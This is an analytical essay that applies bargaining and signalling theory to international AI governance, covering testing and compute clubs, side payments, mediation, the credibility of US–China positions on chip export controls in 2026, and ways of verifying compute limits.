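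A small club could also start alone. If each of three members has a 90 per cent chance of being satisfied, as in the opening example, all three are satisfied 73 per cent of the time. Outsiders may then enjoy the benefits without contributing. Harstad sets out a standard model in which this happens even when nobody has private information. Each unit of contribution is worth 1 to every country, and contributing *x* costs a country *x*²/2. A country acting alone contributes 1, while each member of a club of *m* countries contributes *m*.

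In a club of three, each member contributes 3, which costs 4 more than contributing 1. A member that left would save that 4 but lose 2 from the fall in its own contribution and another 2 because the remaining members would each contribute one unit less, so it has no reason to leave. In a club of four, a member would save 7.5 by leaving and lose only 6, so it does better to leave. The largest stable club therefore has three members. Real coalitions are often larger, and Harstad notes that other assumptions about costs and benefits can give quite different numbers.

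A testing club has an advantage over a compute club because it can withhold its results from governments that do not pay. Dearden shows that the possibility of exclusion discourages parties from understating their interest, since reporting a low figure raises the risk of being left out. When the cost is fixed and the group can exclude non-payers, an auction-like procedure approaches full efficiency as the group grows. However, exclusion sometimes keeps out a party that could have benefited at little extra cost. In safety testing, this would also harm other countries if an excluded government then approved a dangerous model that the club had already examined.

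A compute club cannot keep non-members from benefiting from a slower AI race. It would probably do best to start with the few governments whose developers could exceed its compute limit, then persuade others to join by offering something it can withhold from non-members, such as chips or access to models.

### Paying for consent

Side payments can win over a government that would lose from a deal, but they also reward governments for claiming they would lose. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, models two states that can cooperate shallowly or deeply. Deep cooperation produces more but requires changes that are hard to reverse. After making them, a "vulnerable" state would be in a very weak position if cooperation broke down, so its partner could demand new terms. Each state knows whether it is vulnerable, but its partner does not.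 A government might become vulnerable by closing its own testing institute to rely on a joint one.

Suppose deep cooperation between two states is worth 4 in total. If it later broke down, a vulnerable state would get −7 and any other state −1. When the states renegotiate, each gets its breakdown payoff plus half of what the pair gains by cooperating rather than breaking down. Two states of the same kind get 2 each. In a mixed pair, the vulnerable state gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both knew this, a side payment of at least 1 would persuade the vulnerable state to take part, and its partner would still gain up to 4.

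A state that is not vulnerable gains by claiming that it is. The claim brings in a payment of 1 if its partner isn't vulnerable either, and saves it from paying 1 if its partner is. Compensation based only on what states say about themselves therefore can't support the deal. Urpelainen finds that when only one of the two states is vulnerable, they may have to settle for shallow cooperation, which produces less, and that the vulnerable state sometimes pays the other one. He notes that Canada, which feared dependence on the United States, made most of the concessions in their 1988 free trade agreement.

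He discusses two partial remedies. A vulnerable state could send a costly signal, but suitable acts may be rare because states that are not vulnerable usually find policy changes easier. Or the states could let an international body control the changes, so that neither could use the other's dependence to reopen the deal. A jointly run testing centre might work this way, but a compute limit would be harder to hand over because the chips would stay on national territory.

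Side payments can also slow talks down. Harstad (2007), in *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*, studies two countries that bargain over a common problem when each knows its own preferences best. A country shows its reluctance by delaying, as he explains in a related report, *Uniform or Different Policies*. If reluctance can earn compensation or a gentler policy, both countries have more reason to hold out. A uniform policy suits local circumstances less well but gives the countries less to bargain over. Harstad derives conditions under which they do better to adopt a uniform policy, and conditions under which they do better to prohibit side payments.

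The prospect of payment may affect whom a government sends. In Harstad (2008), *Do Side Payments Help?*, each side appoints a delegate who values the project less than the side itself does, because a reluctant delegate gets better terms. Reluctant delegates then approve too few projects. Side payments do harm when the parties are similar, the project is typically valuable and its value is very uncertain. A reluctant delegate need not misrepresent anything, since she may sincerely dislike the deal, but her government has made its position stricter by choosing her.

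The case for side payments is that some deals are impossible without them. Harstad concedes this for deals that one party would otherwise refuse. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay argue more generally in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* that cooperation between states is usually inefficient when they can't compensate one another. Their example is a dispute over American cotton subsidies, which the World Trade Organization ruled unlawful in 2008. The United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year and kept the subsidies. This suited both governments better than the alternatives, although trade experts criticised it.

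Kennard and colleagues also find that side payments can raise the risk of failure when one state's outside option is private. With payments available, the state making the offer proposes the policy with the largest combined gain and adjusts only the payment. Without payments, it can improve its offer only by conceding on policy. If a small concession hurts it only a little and benefits the other side a lot, its best offer may be more generous, and so more likely to succeed.

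A promised payment is also worth less if nobody can enforce it. *Side Payments in World Politics* (2025) identifies this as a central difficulty, since states have few ways to make binding agreements. Computing time delivered on signature would therefore be more persuasive than a promise of chips in five years. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, the same research found that states are more likely to keep to the terms when a payment costs them little.

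For a shared testing programme among similar institutes, it seems better to start with the same obligations for every member and no compensation. Tailoring the terms to each member would gain little compared with the delays that bargaining over them could cause. Parties to a compute limit would differ much more. A country that had to give up a planned AI industry might refuse to sign without compensation, and the others would then want evidence of the loss beyond its own description.

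### What a broker can add

A mediator cannot force anyone to accept a deal, but she can hear things in confidence that neither side would tell the other. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) find that in disputes where only each side knows its own strength, such a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator who can enforce her decisions. She improves on direct talks because she can avoid telling a strong side that its opponent is weak.

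Suppose a strong government would get 65 if talks with a weak rival failed and 30 if talks with a strong one failed. The broker recommends an equal division worth 50 to each. If the two sides had told each other their strength directly, the government would refuse this division on learning that its rival was weak. A broker can avoid this by sometimes recommending an equal division to unequal pairs, so that the recommendation doesn't reveal the rival's strength. If the government then thinks a weak and a strong rival are equally likely, it expects 47.5 from failure and accepts.

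The broker must also give weak governments a reason to be honest with her. If claiming to be strong always brought better terms, every government would do it. One way to prevent this is to let some talks fail when both sides say they are strong, so that a weak side that pretends risks losing the agreement. If the broker is known to want an agreement on any terms, the sides won't believe she would let talks fail, and both will have a reason to exaggerate.

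Confidentiality is just as important, because a leak, or even the expectation of one, would turn a private disclosure into a concession. An earlier version of the paper, *Mediation and Peace* (2010), found that mediation improved on direct talks when the conflict was intense or the sides knew little about each other. The model also has only two sides. In a larger group, a mediator without money or the power to compel would still face Mailath and Postlewaite's limit, which applies whether or not the parties use a mediator.

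Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain would like to be an "honest broker" in drawing up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He said the issue would be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. LBC expected this to cause friction with Donald Trump, who had said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence".

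The G20 has 21 members, counting the European Union and the African Union, and works by consensus. If each member had an independent 90 per cent chance of being satisfied, all of them would be satisfied 11 per cent of the time. General principles should win agreement more often, because governments give up little by accepting them, but for the same reason the principles might change little. Harstad's work on uniform policies gives some support to Burnham's preference for a single set of standards, since members could not hold out for special terms. A government could still hold out for weaker standards for everybody.

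Britain is also an interested party. Its AI Security Institute depends on access to American models, which Washington had just restored after a dispute, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, planned to argue that Britain needs more technology of its own to have a greater say over AI. Other governments might reasonably hesitate to tell British officials their true minimum terms if they suspected Washington would learn them. As host, Britain would also want the summit to succeed, which makes it harder to convince anyone that it would let the talks fail. It could ease both concerns by giving the confidential part of the work to a person or body that sells no models, does not depend on access to them and is not hosting the summit.

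## Telling a real refusal from a bargaining stance in the US–China talks

American officials say that their controls on chip exports to China are not up for negotiation, and Chinese officials keep trying to discuss them. Beijing would do better to drop the subject and settle for whatever else is on offer if Washington means it, but should keep pressing if Washington is only holding out for a better offer. The statement alone can't settle which is true, because a government would say the same in either case. An observer has to look for acts that would hurt a government more if it were bluffing than if it meant to refuse.

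### Acts that a bluffer would avoid

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It uses the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of four kinds of costly signal. The paper applies them to showing restraint rather than toughness, but all four can also support a refusal, though some do so better than others.

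Suppose a government says it can't accept the current offer and needs a better one. If its minimum terms are lax, it would gain 3 from the current offer and 5 from the better one. If they are strict, it would lose 1 from the current offer and gain 1 from the better one. The other side doesn't know whether the government's minimum terms are lax or strict.

*Tying hands* means making it damaging to back down later. The government might publicly pledge to reject the deal on the table, when breaking that pledge would do it political damage worth 4. The pledge does not hurt a strict government, which would have refused anyway. A lax government that has made the pledge would lose more than it gained by accepting, so it gets nothing unless the other side gives way. It will therefore make the pledge only if it thinks the chance of the other side giving way is above 60 per cent.

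Patell and Guest's model of tying hands concerns a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, and a rival that must decide whether to attack first. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 10 by using its advantage against the rival. If it would lose 6 by breaking a promise of restraint, it will make the promise and break it later, for a net gain of 4. If it would lose 12, it will make the promise and keep it. In the basic model, tying hands can therefore make the rival safe, but it can't reveal whether the state is aggressive, because a peaceful state would make the same promise.

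The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that a negotiator who binds herself to a position may bind herself to one that the other side can't meet. In the example, a lax government that puts the chance of a better deal at 70 per cent will make the pledge. In the other 30 per cent of cases, the pledge turns its bluff into a real refusal, and it has to turn down a deal that both sides wanted. If both sides make incompatible pledges, the talks must fail.

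A public red line is the most common way for a government to commit itself to a position, and its force depends on how easily outsiders could see a breach and who would punish it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, but a refusal to sell chips to China is a promise to voters at home, who may care more about it. The wording also affects how clear a breach would be. "No chip above this performance" is a much firmer red line than "export controls are not negotiable", which leaves room for argument about what counts as negotiating.

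*Sunk costs*, which a party bears immediately whatever happens later, are a poor test of a refusal. If the other side believes the signal, the lax government gains 2, the difference between the two deals, while the strict one gains only 1. The lax government will therefore accept any sunk cost that the strict one would. Patell and Guest reach the same result for restraint, since an aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from not being attacked. A sunk cost can separate the two kinds of government only if the act itself hurts the strict one less. Lost chip sales, for example, hurt a government less if it really wants to keep the chips out of China.

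*Installment costs* come due in the future, whatever the party does. Quek's example is the upkeep of a military base abroad. As a pure expense, upkeep has the same weakness as a sunk cost. An installment cost is a better signal when it buys something that only a sincere party wants, such as inspectors who will enforce chip controls for years. A government that expected to trade the controls away soon would be paying for inspectors it didn't need.

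*Reducible costs* are costs that a party pays now and can partly recover later, depending on what it does. Quek's example is a bomb shelter, which repays some of its cost if war comes. The equivalent in bargaining is spending that is useful mainly if the talks fail. China's spending on its own chip industry is partly of this kind, because it is worth more if American controls stay. A government that expected Washington to lift them soon would have less reason to spend so heavily. The spending also improves China's outside option, so it can make China's minimum terms stricter as well as more believable. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could signal restraint by housing many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and forfeiting them if it attacked a rival. They warn that an aggressive state might not mind the loss, or might take the chips back by force.

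Delay works better than a sunk cost because a party that waits loses in proportion to what it would have gained. Suppose that waiting a year for the better deal would destroy half its value. A lax government would get 2.5 by waiting, less than the 3 it could have now, so it signs. A strict government would get 0.5 by waiting and nothing by signing now, so it waits. But both sides then lose half the gain, even though one of them was honest from the start.

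### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. At those meetings, the two sides agreed to improve communication about AI risks and to extend a trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Shortly before the September summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing had wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than anything else. After the summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue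 and a channel for reporting incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents.

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. American suppliers now need a licence to sell such chips to data centres that give Chinese customers large amounts of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, VOA reported, and sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences. China's commerce ministry said the next day it would take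 countermeasures "if the US persists", and called for talks to settle the two sides' differences, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

The ministry's threat did little to commit Beijing to act, because it specified no measure or date, so nobody could say exactly when Beijing had failed to carry it out. A promise to restrict rare-earth exports on a given day would have been harder to abandon. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Chinese account called for coordination on AI safety and did not address the chip rule, The Straits Times reported.

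The main result on AI was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. Bessent called this a major achievement of the trip in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how it would work. The two sides had still only agreed in principle to explore the notification system.

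As of late November 2026, no government is publicly known to have negotiated a compute limit with another. American export controls restrict China's computing power, but Washington imposed them alone and they do not cap American developers' compute. The 330-chip threshold triggers a licence requirement and is not an agreed cap.

Beijing went ahead with the dialogue and the military understanding even as the chip controls became tighter, so it didn't treat looser controls as a condition for modest agreements like these. It might well set that condition for a compute limit, which would require a much larger sacrifice.

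### Are the chip controls really off the table?

The November rule is some evidence that Washington means what it says. It costs American suppliers sales and burdens trade with five countries that are not its targets. It also risked spoiling a summit that Trump wanted to go well, when a government that cared little about the controls could have waited another week. Trump's wish for good relations with Xi had already helped delay the rule for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*.

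This evidence deserves limited weight for two reasons. A government that planned to trade its controls away might tighten them first to have more to give up. The rule may also have had little to do with the talks. VOA reported that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, attributed the rule to the spying scandal that had just led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. If he is right, Washington was responding mainly to pressure at home, and the rule is weak evidence of what it would accept from Beijing.

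The rule is also easy to undo, because the executive branch issued it as an interim measure and can suspend it without asking Congress. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict remote access to American technology. Such a law would constrain a president more, because he could not lift its restrictions on his own as part of a deal.

Washington has bargained over export controls before. When it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip, to China in July 2025, Bessent called the earlier restriction a "negotiating chip". That November, under a deal with Beijing, Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths. A month later, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China.

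These concessions do not show that American officials misrepresented their minimum terms in 2026. Washington got something valuable for suspending the ownership rule, so the suspension would not count under the outward test even if officials had earlier called the rule untouchable. A government can also decide that something it used to trade is no longer negotiable. But an observer who knew this history would reasonably doubt that export controls as a whole were beyond negotiation.

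The open split among American officials raises a different doubt. Bessent wanted tougher action on chips, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured a less restrictive approach. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Asked about the dispute, Trump told reporters that one view was to avoid insulting China and another was to do whatever was necessary. "You can't say either is wrong or right," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times.

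The US officials' quarrel seems unlikely to have been staged to draw concessions to the milder one, because Bessent publicly blamed another department for inaction and Lutnick suffered a visible defeat. A simpler explanation is that the government had no settled minimum until Trump chose one, and that he could choose differently next time. An official who then calls the controls non-negotiable may be sincerely reporting that week's position, but Beijing still has reason to ask again later, much as it would if she were bluffing. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A government's signal can be truthful about what it wants today and still be weak evidence of what it will want after its personnel change or it changes its mind.

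Trump's remarks after the summit suggest that the firmer limit is on advanced chips. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that on 20 November he indicated he would keep restrictions on advanced chips but might still allow sales of older generations. Bessent said the same day that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

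The refusal is believable in a narrow form. Washington probably would not sell China its newest chips in return for cooperation on AI safety, and in September it kept chip controls out of the safety talks. The broader claim, that no export control is open to bargaining, is much weaker. What counts as "older" will also change, because today's best chip will be an older generation in a few years. Washington could then relax the controls without negotiating over them, and both governments could say they had kept to their positions.

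### How beliefs about the race set minimum terms

In talks over a compute limit, each government's minimum terms would depend on how it expected to fare without one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields, or pause to make it safe. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both, a figure based on surveys of experts. Each state's choice depends on how far ahead one of them is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, and how uncertain the technology is.

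If both states consider a loss of control bad enough, each does best to pause whatever the other does. If neither considers it that bad, both race. In between, each may be willing to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the trailing state races to catch up. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. A smaller prize for winning makes pausing more attractive, as does moderate uncertainty about whether the race can be won at all.

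A simple extension of the model turns these beliefs into minimum terms. If a safe victory is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and catastrophe is worth −*C*, a state that expects to win an unrestricted race with probability *p* values that race at 0.85*p* − 0.15*C*. If a compute limit would remove the risk of catastrophe and both states would keep to it, the state should accept any limit that leaves it with a chance of winning of at least 0.85*p* − 0.15*C*.

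| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Least chance acceptable to a state that expects to win 80% of the time | Least chance acceptable to a state that expects to win 50% of the time | Least chance acceptable to a state that expects to win 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 42.5% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 60.5% | 35% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 53% | 27.5% | 2% |

If the two states agree that the leader has an 80 per cent chance, a bargaining zone exists even when *C* is zero. Their minimums add up to well under 100 per cent because the limit removes a 15 per cent risk that neither would win anything. If the leader thinks its chance is 80 per cent but the trailing state thinks the race is even, their minimums add up to 110.5 per cent when *C* is zero, and no limit can satisfy both even if each is honest. When *C* is 0.5, the minimums add up to 95.5 per cent, so a narrow zone exists, and it is wider when *C*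 is 1. Greater fear of losing control can therefore make a deal possible between states that disagree about who is winning.

This gives each government a reason to hide its fear. A leader that privately puts *C* at 1 would accept a 53 per cent chance of winning, but by claiming to see no danger it can hold out for 68 per cent. Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins" implies that the loser gets very little, which would make American terms stricter if he believes it. Beijing says it isn't seeking an all-powerful AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. If so, it would have less to give up under a compute limit than Washington, but perhaps also less reason to make concessions for one. Each statement also helps its side bargain, whether or not it is sincere.

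Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters from researchers and opinion polls. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The letters and polls are evidence of what experts and the public think, but a negotiator would need to know what a few leaders believe. The model comes from an unreviewed preprint and has only two states and a single choice between racing and pausing. In the model, a state can also gain by racing while the other pauses, which the table leaves out. A state might therefore sincerely find the terms of a compute limit acceptable but sign only if it could verify the other side's compliance.

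### When one side's minimum became known

Governments have bargained over a ratio of military strength before. At the Washington Naval Conference, which opened on 12 November 1921, one side learned the other's true minimum during the talks. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed limiting the largest warships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 10:10:6. Japan's delegates asked for 7 instead of 6, which they described as essential to their country's defence.

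An American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. On 28 November, Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and America, and set out how far they could retreat. If necessary, they should fall back to a ratio of 10:6.5 between American and Japanese capital ships. If that failed, they could accept the American ratio of 10:6, but should then seek a guarantee that the powers would reduce, or at least not extend, their defences in the Pacific. On 10 December Tokyo authorised them to accept 10:6, and by 15 December the three governments had announced an agreement. The treaty they signed on 6 February 1922 gave Japan 315,000 tons of capital ships to America's 525,000, exactly 10:6.

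Under the outward test, Japan's retreat from 7 to 6 proves little, because Japan gained something in return. The treaty froze fortifications across much of the western Pacific, and Japan kept the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted it to scrap. The telegrams are much better evidence, because they show that from 28 November Tokyo's instructions allowed a ratio lower than the one its delegates were calling essential. If the delegates kept presenting 7 as a minimum after receiving those instructions, they were misrepresenting Japan's terms. What they said earlier in November may have been sincere. Japan's minimum also included the guarantee about Pacific defences, which Tokyo attached to its acceptance of 10:6.

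The telegrams were convincing because Tokyo didn't intend the Americans to see them. If a Japanese delegate had told Hughes in confidence that Japan would accept 6, Hughes might have wondered whether it would settle for even less. Newspaper reports of the split in Trump's cabinet also seem to reveal a government's internal thinking, but they are weaker evidence because the officials who talk to reporters know that Beijing will read the stories.

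The disclosure helped the conference reach agreement. Hughes could insist on 10:6 with much less risk of wrecking the talks because he did not have to guess whether Japan would walk out. A negotiator who knows the other side's limit has no reason to demand more than it can give. When an institute demands 6 weeks from a developer that can offer only 4, the talks fail because the institute is guessing at that limit.

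The disclosure probably hurt Japan. The difference between 10:6 and 10:6.5 was about 26,000 tons, less than one large battleship, and the difference between 10:6 and 10:7 was about 52,000 tons. It is uncertain how much of this Japan lost because of the codebreakers, since Hughes had opened at 10:6 with British support and might have prevailed without the telegrams. But reading them removed his main reason to compromise. If Japan had also been reading his instructions, it would have known whether he could accept 10:6.5, and the two sides might have settled somewhere between their limits.

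Yardley described the operation in a 1931 memoir, which caused an outcry in Japan. Many Japanese naval officers already resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired two years later. The memoir was at most a minor reason. Still, a government that learns the other side had read its instructions during the talks has reason to think the terms unfair, and it may guard its true minimum more closely next time.

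## What verification can and cannot do

American codebreakers learned Japan's minimum terms in 1921 because Tokyo had written them down without knowing others would read them. Negotiators can seldom count on such access, so proposals for AI agreements rely on verification. Inspectors can check whether a party is keeping an agreement, and auditors can often check the facts it gives as reasons for its position. Nobody can inspect a party's minimum terms, because they are a preference. A party could disclose its negotiating instructions, but it might have written them for that purpose.

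Suppose a developer says it can allow at most 4 weeks of testing because each further week would cost it $10 million. An auditor could confirm that figure from the company's accounts. After the agreement was signed, an inspector could confirm that the testers got their 4 weeks. Neither would learn that the developer would have accepted 6 weeks, at an extra cost of $20 million, to keep the government's goodwill.

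### How compliance checks change a party's minimum

Compliance verification affects what a party can sincerely accept. Suppose two governments are dividing benefits worth 100 from a compute limit. Without a deal, each expects 40, because a race would waste the other 20. If each were certain the other would comply, it would accept any share of 40 or more, so the bargaining zone would run from a 40–60 to a 60–40 split.

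Now suppose each sees a 25 per cent chance that the other will cheat undetected and leave it with only 10. A promised share of 50 is then worth 40 on average, so each government needs at least 50, and only an equal split satisfies both. If the chance of undetected cheating is any higher, no split does. Inspections that cut it to 10 per cent lower each minimum to about 43 and reopen the zone. (The example leaves out what a government might gain by cheating itself.)

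A government that demands 50 when it cannot detect cheating may be telling the truth. If it signs for 44 after the parties agree on inspections, the shift is not a sign of misrepresentation under the outward test, because the agreement on inspections is a relevant change. But good inspections also remove the excuse that cheating can't be detected, so a government that still demands 50 needs some other reason, which the inspections can't confirm.

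### What the AI proposals would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides compliance verification into two tasks. The first is to check that a party's declared uses of computing power are what it says they are and obey the rules. The second is to check that it has no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. The paper's proposals cover only work that needs thousands of AI chips for several months.

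The simplest way to start is to count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which countries would declare their chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres to count them and install cameras to make sure none left. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to admit inspectors. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a country could train a model across many small sites.

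Counting chips does not show how they are being used. A data centre could keep a register of its computing work, and a verifier could check the register by re-running a sample of that work in a separate facility that both sides trust. These checks aim to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. For example, 10,000 chips supply 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. If a banned training run would need 6 million, the data centre has to account for more than 18 million.

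| Method | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations, chip counts and cameras | Where declared chips are, and that they stay there | Inspectors need physical access, and smuggled chips may escape the count |
| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where a chip is, without a visit | Whoever extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Re-running declared work | That the register of work is accurate | Needs a facility that both sides trust with sensitive code |
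| Devices that read traffic between chips or measure power use | That chips are doing what the register says | Someone has to design, build and vet the devices |
| Slow connections between small groups of chips | That the chips can answer users but can't efficiently join a large training run | Needs physical access and continued monitoring |
| Tests in a secured part of a chip | That the model tested is the model in use, without showing it to the tester | Existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state |
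| Interviews and protected whistleblowing | Almost any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |

Much of the verification technology is not yet usable. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though they thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade the technical methods until there is substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

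A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, gives an idea of how much monitoring a strict limit would require. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many organisations that could not build a frontier model.

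Even a perfect verification system would only check compliance with the rule that governments had written. Baker and colleagues point out that a limit on computation, or on a score in a safety test, might not achieve what the governments wanted.

### Checking the reasons a party gives

Inspectors who count chips to check compliance could also test claims made in the negotiations. If a government says it needs a higher ceiling because it is far behind, its chip count is relevant evidence. Verifying a claim would often be simpler than an inspection, because the party making it already has the evidence and only has to decide whether to show it.

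In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why a party may find it hard to stay silent. Suppose access could cost a developer 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, with equal probability. The developer can prove the figure from records it can't forge, and the government will pay whatever it believes the cost to be. If no developer showed its records, the government would pay the average, 30. A developer with a cost of 50 would therefore show them. The average among the rest would then be 25, so a developer with a cost of 40 would show them too. The same reasoning applies to costs of 30 and then 20, so the government takes silence to mean a cost of 10.

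This reasoning assumes that disclosure is free and that everybody knows the developer has the records. If a developer lost 12 by disclosing, because the records revealed something to competitors, only developers with costs of 40 or 50 would disclose. One with a cost of 30 would get 18 by disclosing, but 20 by staying silent, which is the average cost among the silent developers. Silence would then reveal little about what any one developer was hiding.

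A government can also pay to check claims. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied lenders who can't see a borrower's profits without a costly audit. Borrowers gain nothing by exaggerating their profits, so these lenders do best to audit only when a borrower reports too little to repay the debt in full. By the same reasoning, an institute should check developers that claim high costs and accept the word of those that report low ones.

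The institute does not need to check every claim. Suppose a developer gains 2 if the institute believes its false claim of high cost and loses 8 if a check exposes it. If the institute checks a share *p* of such claims, the developer's average gain from a false claim is 2 × (1 − *p*) and its average loss is 8 × *p*. These are equal when *p* is one fifth, so checking one claim in five removes the gain. If a check exposes a false claim only half the time, the institute has to check two in five. If the developer loses only 2 when exposed, the institute has to check half of the claims, even if a check always exposes a false one.

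The institute also has to keep checking claims even when the policy is working. Once developers make only honest claims, each check costs money and finds nothing, so a director with a tight budget will want to stop. Developers will then benefit from making false claims again. To prevent this, the director could choose which claims to check by lot under a published rule, or pay an outside auditor in advance.

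Economists have extended this work to decisions involving several parties. In 2014, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman studied how to award a single prize that several claimants want, when payments are impossible and checks are costly. Under the best rule, the organiser picks a favoured claimant beforehand. If nobody else's claim, less the cost of checking it, exceeds a set threshold, the favoured claimant gets the prize without a check. Otherwise, the organiser checks the strongest claim and gives that claimant the prize if the claim is true. A testing network could use such a rule to decide which member gets a spare block of computing time.

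In 2020, Albin Erlanson and Andreas Kleiner studied a choice between a new policy and the status quo. Under their best rule, members can vote for or against the policy, or make a specific claim about how much it would help or hurt them. Specific claims carry more weight than votes, and the organiser checks one only if it would decide the outcome. With 27 governments, very few claims might need checking. But the rule can impose a policy on members who voted against it, which governments with vetoes would not allow. Both models also assume that a check reveals exactly how much a party values the outcome. A real auditor can confirm a cost or a chip count, but not how much a government cares about either.

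A developer might refuse to let testers read its training records, saying that access would expose trade secrets. A reviewer bound to confidentiality could find out whether the records contain valuable secrets, how many contractors already see them, and whether supervised reading would protect those secrets. OpenAI let METR and Redwood read its agents' transcripts in August, subject to redaction, so developers evidently can show outsiders some sensitive material. The developer's claim looks weak if hundreds of contractors can already open the records. If only a few employees can, the claim may be true, but the developer might still accept the risk in return for faster clearance of its next model.

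The one-in-five figure also depends on serious consequences for a developer caught giving a false reason. An ordinary access agreement has no penalty for a false reason given during the talks, though the parties could write one in, such as a duty to grant fuller access. The developer's reputation might also suffer. But whether something is a trade secret is partly a matter of judgement, so a very large penalty might lead honest developers to give up legitimate protection for fear that a reviewer would disagree.

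### When inspection reveals too much

A party may refuse inspection even if it intends to comply. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure the other side without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. Sometimes no level of monitoring can do both.

In the model, one state could arm in secret and a rival could attack it or start an arms race. In a simplified version with invented figures, a year of secret arming costs the state 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. Success would be worth 60, so the expected gain from cheating is 5. A deal saves the two states a combined 20 by avoiding a race. The state loses its share of that saving if its arming succeeds, since success is visible, or if it fails and the rival detects the attempt.

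If satellites and spies alone give a 10 per cent chance of detection, a cheating state loses its share 19 per cent of the time. Even with the whole 20 as its share, its expected loss would be 3.8, so it would cheat. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 50 per cent, it loses its share 55 per cent of the time, and a share of just over 9 is enough to deter it from cheating. That leaves nearly 11 for the rival. But the inspectors may also learn where the state's defences are weak. The deal can survive if this knowledge would make an attack worth 5 more to the rival than having no deal. If the increase would be 12, the rival would rather attack, so the state won't let the inspectors in.

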